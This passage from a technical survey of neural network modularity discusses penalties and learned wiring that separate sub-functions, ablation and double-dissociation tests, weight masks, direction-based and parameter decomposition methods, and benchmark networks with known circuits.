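| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | after the first | 1 |

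This rule does not need the number of clusters in advance, unlike ordinary spectral clustering. It is also strict, since links one-fifth as strong as the main ones are enough to turn two modules into one here. In the experiment with four functions, the largest gap correctly came after the fourth eigenvalue with Poisson and multiplicative noise.

Stronger noise widened this gap but also made the network less accurate. Qian and colleagues measured both effects over five runs and chose σ = 0.1 as a compromise. Most of their other results on the structure of the connections come from individual networks, without a recovery rate.

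#### A penalty with the same effect

Qian and colleagues also replaced the noise with a penalty that multiplies each unit's squared activity by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. This penalty separated the channels in the deep network, while an L2 penalty on the weights did not. Penalizing activity alone also separated them but left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because it barely penalizes the activity of a unit whose outgoing weights are close to zero.

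Dropout at a rate of 0.05 also separated the channels. Switching off a unit of activity h with probability p creates an error with mean square ph², which grows with activity as it does under multiplicative noise. Earlier experiments on handwritten digits suggested that dropout raises clustering scores by creating near-copies of units. On this task the channels match known sub-functions, so copying can't be the whole effect of dropout.

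A harder test used two tasks in which the second and third channels had to mix. In one, the network had to combine the two inputs before applying the curved functions, and in the other it had to apply the functions first and then combine their results. With the new penalty, the first network had three modules in its first hidden layer and four in the later ones. The second kept four modules through all its hidden layers and mixed two of them only at the output. Both networks mixed signals only where the task required it. This is better evidence than a test with four independent channels, because it shows that the method can also place a shared step at the right depth.

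### Penalties that favour few weights

The tasks in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (October 2026) have more in common with each other. Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained one network to apply five rules to the same pair of seven-bit numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each answer is the last seven bits of the result. The network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units and a separate block of seven outputs for each rule.

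The penalty, a form of L1, is the average absolute weight in each layer, summed over the layers and scaled by a multiplier. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks at each penalty strength. The strengths they report are labels for the settings rather than the multipliers themselves, so a strength of 5 corresponds to a multiplier of 1 in the loss.

#### The specialization score

They scored each weight by its effect on each rule. This effect can be measured directly by setting the weight to zero and computing the average squared change in that rule's outputs. To follow the networks during training, they used an estimate based on derivatives, which takes less computation. In each layer and for each rule, they kept the scores of the top quarter of weights and set the rest to zero. They also adjusted for differences in the size of the rules' outputs.

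A specialization score then shows how far each weight's importance is concentrated on one rule. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that belong to the five rules, its score is

z = (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

| How the weight's importance is divided | z |
|---|---|
| all for one rule | 1 |
| 95% for one rule, 5% for another | 0.88 |
| equally between two rules | 0.38 |
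| equally among three rules | 0.17 |
| equally among all five | 0 |

The score for a block of weights is the average of z over those weights, with more important weights counting for more. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median score for the weights into the last hidden layer was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 with a penalty of strength 5. A score of 0.277 is between the scores for a weight shared equally by two rules and a weight shared equally by three. A weight would score 0.883 if 95 per cent of its importance belonged to one rule.

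Separation developed gradually, and at strength 5 the median for this block was 0.516 after 1,000 passes. Doubling the strength to 10 sped up early separation but gave about the same final median, 0.874. The weights into the first hidden layer remained much less specialized throughout, and those into the second were in between. This makes sense because the rules share inputs and intermediate results. For example, a(a + b) equals a² + ab, and two of the other rules compute a² and ab.

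An L2 penalty led to less specialization in the deeper layers than an L1 penalty did, probably because L2 shrinks weights without pushing them to zero. Lange and colleagues found in 2022 that L1 had a surprisingly weak effect on Q. The two results may be compatible, because Q measures similarity between units on a task without agreed parts, while the new score uses rules that the researchers already know.

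The calculation uses that knowledge. It also keeps only the top quarter of scores, so a weight just below the cut-off counts as having no effect on a rule, which can make the weight look more specialized. Shi and colleagues used the same cut-off with and without the penalty, so the cut-off is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

#### Keeping one rule's weights

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights selected for one rule, which they call a "functional token", are enough to carry out that rule. They kept these weights, set all the others to zero at once, and compared the accuracy with that of the full network. At penalty strength 5, the selected weights performed almost as well as the full network on their own rule, although they made up a much smaller share of the network than the weights selected without a penalty. In the network with the smallest selection, the weights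 for a(a + b) were about 1 per cent of the total.

Accuracy on the other rules fell, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the test also removes output weights. Weights that lead to another rule's outputs don't affect the chosen rule, so the test always sets them to zero. Those outputs then receive nothing from the hidden layers and give the same answer to every question, no matter how much the rules share hidden units. Their remaining accuracy is how often that constant answer is right. The test therefore shows that a small set of weights is sufficient for a rule, but the specialization score is better evidence that the hidden weights are separate.

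The researchers also joined these sets of weights without retraining. To compute a(a + b), they used the addition weights to find a + b, then gave the result and a to the multiplication weights. They also computed a² and ab separately and gave both to the addition weights. At strengths 5 and 10, both methods were at least as accurate as the full network on this rule, so the extracted weights can work on results from other parts. But the full network also has separate outputs for addition and multiplication, so two complete copies of it could be connected in the same way. The researchers did not test this, so it is unclear how much the extraction contributes.

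### Learned wiring

A third approach uses the positions of units. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) describes a forerunner, brain-inspired modular training, which places the units in a space and favours short connections between them. LeWi (Learned Wiring), by Zhou and colleagues, learns the positions during training.

Each unit has a position in three dimensions, and it can connect to a unit in the next layer only if the squared distance between them, d², is less than 1.5. An active link has the strength

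w × 1 / (1 + e^(d² − 1.5))

where w is an ordinary weight. At a squared distance of 0.5 the link has 73 per cent of its weight, at 1.4 it has 52 per cent, and at 1.6 it no longer exists. Training adjusts the positions and the weights together. If a stronger link would lower the loss, the two units move closer, and if a weaker one would, they move apart. One movement affects all of a unit's links at once. Two disconnected units no longer attract or repel each other, but they can reconnect if their other links bring them back together.

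LeWi does not penalize having many links, and it does not make every network equally sparse. About 61 per cent of the possible links were active at the start. This share fell to between 29 and 40 per cent on the eight-input functions made of smaller parts, but hardly changed on a single function of all eight inputs.

#### Agreement with the hidden graph

Zhou and colleagues grouped the units in each layer by position and connected two groups if more than half of the possible links between them were active. They then compared the resulting graph with the function's graph using edge F1. "Later links" in the table are those that start at an intermediate value instead of an input.

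| Function | Precision | Recall | F1, all links | F1, later links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-4 tree | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Reuse graph | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Depth-4 tree, mixed sine waves | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Sampled graphs | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

On average, F1 for all links was more than three times that of untrained networks and randomized controls, so training moved the wiring towards the target graph. The agreement was still far from complete. Missing links were more common than false ones, partly because some intermediate values had no matching module. Ordinary dense networks have no positions to cluster, so this comparison can't show how much better LeWi's modules are than theirs.

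Two other tests do allow a comparison. The first measures how well a linear formula predicts each intermediate value from the activity of a hidden layer. In the second, the researchers take the part of a layer's activity that best corresponds to an intermediate value, replace it with activity from another example, and check whether the output changes as it would if that value had changed in the function itself. Both tests use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

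The table shows results for the depth-4 tree with 16,384 training examples, using the best layer for each value and averaging over the values at each level. The reference network's links were fixed in advance to match the graph.

| Test and level of the tree | Dense | LeWi | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, first level | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Decoding, second level | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
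| Decoding, third level | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Replacement, first level | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Replacement, second level | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Replacement, third level | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

LeWi did much better than dense networks on the replacement test at the first two levels, where it nearly matched the reference network. This suggests that the LeWi network uses the intermediate values to produce its output. Decoding alone would be weaker evidence, because in networks trained with the method from *Seeing is Believing*, intermediate values were relatively easy to decode, but replacing them did not affect the output as strongly as that would suggest.

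However, both tests are applied to whole layers, and the replacement test can use any direction of activity in a layer. So they show that intermediate values are present and used, but not that each value has its own module.

#### Where dense networks did better

Separating units can make learning harder if the function has no separate parts. Each figure in the next table is the error averaged over 16 functions and all the training-set sizes, scaled so that always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.

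| Function | Dense | Brain-inspired modular training | LeWi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Reuse graph | 0.271 | 0.211 | 0.179 |
| Depth-4 tree | 0.633 | 0.592 | 0.508 |
| One function of eight inputs | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.085 |

LeWi had the lowest error on the three functions with parts but did worse than a dense network on the single function of eight inputs. The distance cut-off seems to be part of the reason, because when Zhou and colleagues removed it, LeWi improved on this function and got worse on those with parts. Fixing the units' positions, or replacing the learned links with a random sparse pattern, also hurt performance on functions with parts, so having fewer links does not by itself explain the gains.

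On the eight-input function, dense networks made smaller errors than LeWi until the researchers added 24 inputs that had no effect on the answer. LeWi then did better on this function too, probably because it can disconnect the irrelevant inputs. Since LeWi can outperform dense networks by ignoring useless inputs, its better performance is not by itself evidence that a function has separate parts.

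## Testing whether a group of units performs a sub-function

Researchers usually find out what a group of hidden units does by switching it off (ablation) and seeing which abilities the network loses. Hod and colleagues' importance score also uses ablation, but it measures only the overall drop in accuracy, not which part of the task the network got worse at.

Suppose a network can add and multiply, and switching off a group of its units leaves addition perfect but reduces accuracy on multiplication to 40 per cent. The group may perform multiplication, or switching off any group of that size may harm multiplication more than addition.

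In a **double dissociation**, removing one group of units harms only one function, and removing another group harms only the other function. This result rules out the explanation that multiplication is just more fragile than addition. If it were, any removal that harmed addition would also harm multiplication.

Neuroscientists have long used this test on patients with brain injuries. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn it into an index for artificial networks. Each removal causes an intended drop in accuracy, on the group's own task, and an unintended one, on the other task:

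D = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

If the result is negative, D is set to 0. Suppose removing group A lowers performance by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing group B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A. Then D = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

### Why removing one unit at a time can mislead

Ablation can miss units that matter. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both carry the bit x₁, and its output should equal x₁. It outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 0.5, so either unit is enough. In a second network, h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, and the output should be x₁ AND x₂. This network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5, so it needs both units. The table shows the accuracy if all inputs are equally common.

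| Units switched off | Redundant pair | Pair that works together |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| h₁ | 100% | 75% |
| h₂ | 100% | 75% |
| both | 50% | 75% |

A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither unit of the redundant pair does anything, although the network can't do the task when both are removed. For the second pair, adding the two single-unit drops of 25 points would overstate the combined effect, because removing both units also causes a drop of only 25 points.

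The same problem affects groups. If a clustering method puts two copies of a result in different modules, removing either module may do no harm. Shilov and colleagues report a real example, in which six units favour words starting with a vowel and only removing all six had a large effect.

Testing units in pairs as well as singly helps. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) showed this using a synthetic network with redundant and complementary pairs built in. A predictor learned from the results of switching off units singly and in pairs, without access to the network's design. It recovered the redundant pairs well but did not reliably recover the complementary ones. Raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut its average error on unseen removals from 0.0335 to 0.0148, over 30 seeds. Simpler scores, such as the size of a unit's weights, could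 also identify the most critical units, so testing pairs mainly added information about how units depend on each other.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three.

### Masks that find the weights for a known function

Csordás and colleagues avoided this search in 2020 by starting from the function. They name a function that the network can perform, then train a mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which weights to keep. The method works as follows:

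1. Train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping it to 1/(1 + e^(−l)). This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, set the excluded weights to zero, and run the network on examples of the chosen function only.
4. Adjust the numbers to lower the loss plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l's. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
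5. Keep every weight whose final probability is above 0.5.

The penalty lowers the probability of keeping each weight, so only weights that the function needs stay in the mask. Training can't use the derivative of a choice between 0 and 1, so the method substitutes the derivative of a smooth approximation. The mask stays binary because fractional values could rescale the weights and so build a new function.

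Csordás and colleagues used two arithmetic tasks on two-digit numbers, with results taken modulo 100. In the first, a network adds or multiplies two numbers, depending on an extra input, and uses the same input and output units for both operations. The second is the task with two separate additions, each with its own inputs and outputs. The table shows how feedforward networks performed after the researchers removed only the weights in each mask. Before the removal, accuracy was 100 per cent throughout.

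| Weights removed | Accuracy on the first function | Accuracy on the second function |
|---|---|---|
| those for addition | 13% (addition) | 69% (multiplication) |
| those for multiplication | 20% (addition) | 17% (multiplication) |
| those for the first pair | 20% (first pair) | 94% (second pair) |
| those for the second pair | 92% (first pair) | 21% (second pair) |

The two separate additions dissociate clearly by the index above (D = 0.71), while addition and multiplication hardly dissociate (D = 0.03). Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and removing that many weights also ruined addition.

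Addition and multiplication still used partly separate weights. With only the addition weights, the network could add, but it got almost no multiplications right and usually added the numbers instead. The weights for the two operations overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers.

The two additions shared few weights, even though the researchers presented one pair at a time so that the two sums would not need the same units at once. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks readily specialize, using different weights for different functions, but do not readily reuse weights for the same function. How many weights two functions share depends more on whether they use the same inputs and outputs than on how similar they are.

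They checked that this was not a failure of the masks. In one trained network, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the pairs were indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in the hidden layers.

Another test used handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. A network could have learned a new first layer to undo the scrambling and kept everything else, but it shared less than 20 per cent of its weights with earlier tasks while it had free capacity. Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different inputs to it in the same form, and ordinary weights have to do this while also transforming the data.

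Redundancy complicates even this method. The researchers removed only the hidden-layer weights for one addition and left every input and output weight in place. The network still got about 90 per cent of both sums right, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. When they kept only the input and output weights that a mask for the whole task had selected, accuracy on that sum was about 7 per cent. The network apparently contained several subnetworks that could each add the numbers, and the mask had found one of them. A mask therefore identifies weights that are sufficient for a function, as does Shi and colleagues' selection of weights for each arithmetic rule, but other weights may be able to perform the same function.

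### Steps within a single task

Addition and multiplication are separate tasks that a network can do on request. A sub-function is usually a step within a task, and the network is never trained to perform that step alone. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to such steps in *Break It Down*.

The networks saw four images, each with two shapes, and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touched it. The fourth broke this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn the whole pattern as a single template.

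The researchers trained a mask for "inside" on a version of the task in which touching didn't matter. They then tested the network on two kinds of examples, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and one where it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the results should look like this:

| Weights kept | Odd image breaks "inside" | Odd image breaks "touching" |
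|---|---|---|
| all | high | high |
| those for "inside" | high | low |
| all except those for "inside" | low | high |

If the network uses a template, neither removal should affect one kind of example more than the other. Repeating the test with a mask for "touching" gives the other half of a double dissociation.

Lepori and colleagues combined three conditions (inside, touching and the number of shapes) into three rules. They also trained the language model BERT-Small to find the odd sentence out by grammatical agreement. They used three seeds per network and trained each mask three times. They trained the image networks without dropout to keep backup units from compensating for removed ones.

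The results were mostly in the expected direction, though the separation was rarely perfect. In one image network, the weights for "touching" formed a small separate part, while those for number were spread more widely. Language models pretrained on a large body of text separated the steps more consistently than those trained from scratch, but pretraining had no such benefit for image networks.

A mask can create a function as well as reveal one the network already has. Even a network with ten weights has 1,024 possible masks, and earlier work had found that a well-chosen mask gives a network of random weights some accuracy on a task. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks. Three of their sets of results for image networks, including the weak one for number, did not differ significantly from the results for untrained networks. The others did, so their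 separation probably comes from training.

Csordás and colleagues had checked for the same risk by applying a mask to half of a network's layers and leaving the other half unmasked. If the mask had created a new way of computing the function, the two halves should no longer have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The main exception was a very large network on the two additions, perhaps because the mask had cut some of its parallel routes in half.

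Both methods can check a proposed part of a task, but neither can suggest one.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

The reverse experiment is to fix the wiring and test whether separate functions follow. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two halves of 25 units each. Each half was densely linked and recurrent, meaning its units feed into one another from one time step to the next. Only a fraction p of the possible links between the halves were present.

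Each half saw one handwritten digit and had to recognize it, but the right answer also depended on whether the two digits were both even or both odd. The halves therefore needed to exchange only about one bit, the parity of a digit.

The modularity score of this wiring follows directly from p. If each half has n² internal links and pn² links run each way between the halves, each half contains a share 1/(2(1 + p)) of all the links and half of the link ends, so

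Q = 2 × [1/(2(1 + p)) − 1/4] = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| Fraction p | Links in each direction (about) | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 310 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.49 |

Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** they trained a separate small network to name each digit from the activity of one half. In a specialized network, each half reveals its own digit and not the other.
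- **Ablation:** they trained one such reader on both halves together, switched off one half, and measured how much worse the reader did on each digit.
- **Correlation:** they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar the activity of each half remained.

All three gave similar results. Specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. With about 60 links in each direction, a half can pass on far more than one bit, and nothing in the training limits this.

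At that setting, only about 9 per cent of each half's link ends lead to the other half. In Filan and colleagues' pruned image classifiers, about half of a typical cluster's link strength led out of it. The two figures come from very different networks, but they suggest that clusters in trained networks are far from separate enough for their wiring alone to establish what they do. A researcher could use a structural method to recover Béna and Goodman's two halves perfectly and still learn little about which digit each half had processed.

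Scarce resources made specialization more likely. When both halves saw both digits, they specialized mainly if each half was too small to recognize both digits on its own. Specialization disappeared if the two digits were usually the same, because one digit then nearly determined the other. These results come from one simple kind of network. The level of specialization also changed from one time step to the next, so a single measurement can be incomplete.

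### Functions that no group of units carries

Units can also mix two functions that are easy to separate in another way. Take a network that has to report two independent values, a and b, each either −1 or 1. Its two hidden units both carry a mixture:

h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (a − b)/√2

The outputs recover a and b from the mixture. Output A is the sign of (h₁ + h₂)/√2, which equals a, and output B is the sign of (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which equals b. If either expression is zero, the corresponding output is a random sign.

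If we plot the activity with h₁ on one axis and h₂ on the other, a varies along one diagonal and b along the other. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for each function. A researcher can then remove one direction of activity instead of one unit:

| Removed | Output A is based on | A correct | Output B is based on | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit h₁ | (a − b)/2 | 75% | (b − a)/2 | 75% |
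| unit h₂ | (a + b)/2 | 75% | (a + b)/2 | 75% |
| the direction of a | 0 | 50% | b | 100% |
| the direction of b | a | 100% | 0 | 50% |

Removing either unit harms both functions equally, so D is 0. Removing a direction gives a D of 0.5, the maximum when a guess is right half the time. No clustering of units can find this structure, because neither putting h₁ and h₂ together nor putting them apart separates a from b. Their activities are also uncorrelated, so a method based on covariance would have no basis for joining them and might report two modules, neither of which performs either function.

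Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in recurrent networks that had 256 hidden units and had learned 11 tasks neuroscientists use to study cognition. They concentrated on two tasks with no common steps: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained a map that turns the hidden activity into three sets of coordinates, one sufficient for each of the two tasks and one for everything else. To test the map, they set one task's coordinates to zero at every time step, converted the result back into hidden activity, and let the network continue.

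The map was either a rotation, as in the example, or a general linear map, which can also separate directions that are not at right angles. For instance, if h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, no rotation fully separates the two functions, but subtracting h₂ from h₁ does.

| What they removed | D, tanh networks | D, softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| groups of units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| directions found by a rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
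| directions found by a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

One kind of network uses softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as its activation function, and the other uses tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. In the tanh networks, even a trained search for the best groups of units reached only 0.08. Someone who clustered those units would have concluded that the two tasks were inseparable, although they dissociated fairly well along other directions. In the softplus networks, groups of units achieved most of the dissociation.

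With softplus, the general linear map did slightly worse than the rotation. Every rotation is a linear map, so the search evidently does not always find the best split.

#### Could the map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues have good evidence that their map is not so flexible that it could separate anything, which would make the result meaningless. They tried the same method on two pairs of tasks that share most of their steps, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay, and D never exceeded 0.06 even with the most favourable settings. The 0.47 for tanh networks is also the best result over several settings, so the comparison is fair, but a typical setting may have given less.

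More controls used ten tanh networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Groups of units and rotations both gave a D close to 0, and general linear maps averaged 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01.

The value of 0.26 is higher than it looks, because accuracy could fall only from 87 per cent to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the motion directions lowered accuracy to 51 per cent on motion but only to 84 per cent on colour. Removing the colour directions lowered it to 56 per cent on colour and 85 per cent on motion. The separation was incomplete, since removing the leftover coordinates lowered accuracy on both to about 72 per cent.

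These networks also held information in directions they did not depend on. Saha and colleagues used ordinary regression to find one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77) and another that did the same for colour (R² = 0.76). Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

They also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested these separations by checking which images or sentences were closest to each other in each set of coordinates. They did not remove anything, so the results are not double dissociations.

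Like the masks, this method works only for known tasks. The researchers trained the map on examples with correct answers for both tasks, and it splits the activity between only two functions at a time. It can show that a network separates two known functions, but it can't reveal an unknown sub-function.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition is a newer approach that doesn't require a list of functions. It splits a network's weights into components, each of which can run through many units. In the example with h₁ and h₂, suppose that a and b are the inputs. The table of weights, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input, is then the sum of two simpler tables:

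| | Full weights | Component for a | Component for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| into h₁ | 1/√2, 1/√2 | 1/√2, 0 | 0, 1/√2 |
| into h₂ | 1/√2, −1/√2 | 1/√2, 0 | 0, −1/√2 |

Both components use both units, but the network needs only the first component on examples where b is 0. Clustering the units could not produce this division into components.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for finding such components. It trains the components to meet three conditions: they must add up to the original weights, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each must be as simple as possible. A component is simpler when it has a lower rank, which is the number of independent patterns in its weights. Each component in the example has a single pattern, so its rank is 1. For each input, the method uses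 derivatives to estimate which components matter, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and trains them to give the same output as the full network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces this estimate with random masks with learned probabilities. It also starts from rank-1 components. The change means the method needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings.

Researchers check these methods on small networks whose components they know, much as Patil and colleagues used Boolean functions. One such network compresses five inputs into two hidden units, passes the two values through an extra layer that leaves them unchanged, and recovers the inputs. It has seven correct components, one for each input and one for each hidden value. The stochastic method found the correct components in this network and in a larger one with 40 inputs and ten hidden units, while the older method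 failed.

The two methods also give different results for a network in which 50 hidden units compute an approximate function of 100 inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* rejects the earlier account of how this network works. Nobody wired the network by hand, so there is no agreed list of components to check either result against.

A later version tests removals chosen to be as damaging as possible, which should make it harder for a wrong set of components to pass. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), parameter decomposition has been demonstrated on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

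## What success on known functions does not establish

Researchers test clustering methods on functions with known parts so that they can use the methods on tasks whose parts nobody knows. A good recovery rate supports that use only if the modules describe more than the test function, the method's settings suit other tasks, and the method rarely reports parts that do not exist.

### The function and the network

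In a Boolean test, the researcher knows what function the network computes but not how it computes it. Patil and colleagues chose the function graphs, but the weights came from training. Because one function can have several graphs, a mismatch between the clusters and the chosen graph may come from the network, the clustering method or the choice of graph.

Even complete access to a network may not settle how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a multilayer perceptron trained on XOR that was small enough for the researchers to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that can do the task by itself. They also searched the network's activity for places that could hold the intermediate results of two candidate algorithms for XOR. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The researchers tried only these two, although they counted 56 ways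 to write XOR as a formula of depth three.

Modules are coarser than algorithms, so for clustering this matters only when the explanations put the same unit in different groups.

### Networks with a known mechanism

A stricter test uses a network whose workings the researcher knows in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for most language models. A transformer alternates between attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and perceptron blocks, which process each position separately.

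One of their programs calculates, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a perceptron block marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Each variable has its own directions of activity, so we know where to find it.

Compiled networks are unrealistic in that most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. They trained the compression to preserve the output of every layer as well as the final answer. The letter-counting network went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse.

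The compiled version of a network that sorts numbers records where each number should go as a list with a 1 in the right place and 0 everywhere else. The compressed version seems to record the position as a single number instead. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. So a network can keep its function and change its internal code even when training penalizes the change, and training on a truth table includes no such penalty.

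#### Training a network to follow a given circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits came from compiled programs, and the other is a simplified version of one that other researchers had proposed for the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

Their training uses swaps like those in Zhou and colleagues' replacement test. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a component's activity with its activity on another input, the source. The network's output should then change as the circuit's output would after the same swap.

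An earlier version of this training swapped only the components assigned to a step, which left a loophole. Suppose the function is 3x + 2, and the network computes it by adding three components: a = 3x + 2, b = x and c = −x. Only a is supposed to matter. The table uses a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 3.

| Component swapped | Output of the network | Output the circuit requires |
|---|---|---|
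| none | 5 | 5 |
| a | 11 | 11 |
| b | 7 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 5 |

The network passes every test that involves a, although b and c also affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also swapping the unassigned components and penalizing any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until all the swaps gave the right answer on held-out examples.

The result still depends on how one removes a component. Components outside the circuit had almost no effect when Gupta and colleagues swapped their activity or replaced it with its average, but some had an effect when set to zero. A component that always adds 2 to the output would behave this way, since swapping or averaging a constant changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but say that many researchers consider setting activity to zero unreliable. Tests that set weights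 to zero, such as Hod and colleagues' importance score, could also count a constant contribution as part of a function.

Gupta and colleagues used networks with known circuits to compare a method that finds circuits by intervening on links with one that learns which components to keep. The two had seemed about equally good on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On the 16 main networks, the intervention method was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), with about a 74 per cent chance of scoring higher when one result from each method was paired at random.

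But the training may have biased this comparison against the losing method, which depends on gradients, the derivatives a learning algorithm uses to adjust a network. Training left these networks with very small gradients, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the method's poor results. They describe their networks as a worst-case check, arguing that a method that fails on them will not be faithful on the largest language models. If small gradients caused the failure, that argument is too strong, because ordinary networks may not have such small gradients.

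#### Which hidden units belong together?

Neither collection can directly test a method that clusters hidden units. Gupta and colleagues assigned steps to whole attention heads and perceptron blocks, so they did not specify which units inside a block belong together.

Zhou and colleagues divide the hidden units of their reference networks into blocks, one for each intermediate value, and allow links into a block only from the blocks that supply its inputs. This comes closer because it labels the hidden units, but it restricts only what a block can receive, not what the block computes.

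| Test network | What is known in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| trained on a truth table | the function and at least one graph of it | may compute the function another way |
| compiled from a program | every step and its location | unrealistic weights |
| trained with swaps | which heads and blocks carry each step | no labels for hidden units |
| trained with fixed links | which hidden units form each block | the blocks' functions are not fixed |

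One can also run a Boolean test on a fully known network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that one can convert any circuit of logic gates into an equivalent ReLU perceptron in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the circuit. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1, with extra units to carry results past a layer.

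Such a network would be too easy to cluster because the weights between its independent halves are exactly zero, but a researcher could disguise it without changing its outputs. For example, two identical units that carry x₃ could feed y₁ with weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions would cancel exactly, but the two halves would now have strong links between them. The right module for every original unit would still be known. Patil and colleagues did not test their method on networks of this kind, so their recovery rates combine the success of training, pruning and clustering, and cannot be used to tell which stage failed.

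### What a pruned network can prove

Pruning can change how a network works, so the modules in *Neural Sculpting* describe the pruned network and not necessarily the original one. But Patil and colleagues were looking for the structure of the task, which fully answers this objection for some claims.

Suppose a pruned network gives the right answer for every row of the truth table, and no path leads from x₃ to y₁. Changing x₃ cannot change y₁ in this network, so y₁ does not depend on x₃ in the function either. This proof holds no matter how the network was trained or how much it differs from the dense one. Similarly, if every path from the inputs to the outputs passes through a layer of two units, the function can be computed through two intermediate values.

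A complete truth table is enough to show which inputs an output depends on, without a network. With four inputs, comparing the eight pairs of rows that differ only in x₃ shows whether y₁ depends on it. But the table does not list intermediate results, and a network is one way to search for them. A network is also useful when there is no complete table. For two handwritten digits, a pruned network with two separate halves shows that 99 per cent accuracy is possible without comparing the images.

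If a pruned network has no path from an input to an output, that output does not depend on the input. The converse does not hold, because pruning may have stopped early or the effects of the surviving paths may cancel. Pruning also does not establish that the network's parts are the simplest ones available.

Focusing on the task also can't support claims about the original network. Patil and colleagues suggest that dividing a network into modules would make it easier to reverse-engineer, because an analyst could study smaller pieces. This is reasonable for the pruned network, which could replace the original for someone who needs an understandable system. But the pruned network is less helpful for explaining a particular mistake by the original, because it may not make the same mistake. Two networks that are each 99 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 2 per cent of the inputs.

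A direct check would be to take the units that survived pruning in one module, switch them off in the dense network, and see whether only the matching outputs get worse. Redundant units could hide the effect, but a clear result would link the pruned network's modules to the dense network. Patil and colleagues did not report such a check.

### Settings chosen on the test functions

Patil and colleagues tuned and validated the method on the same four function graphs. For pruning, they tried four learning rates with five batch sizes at three depths.

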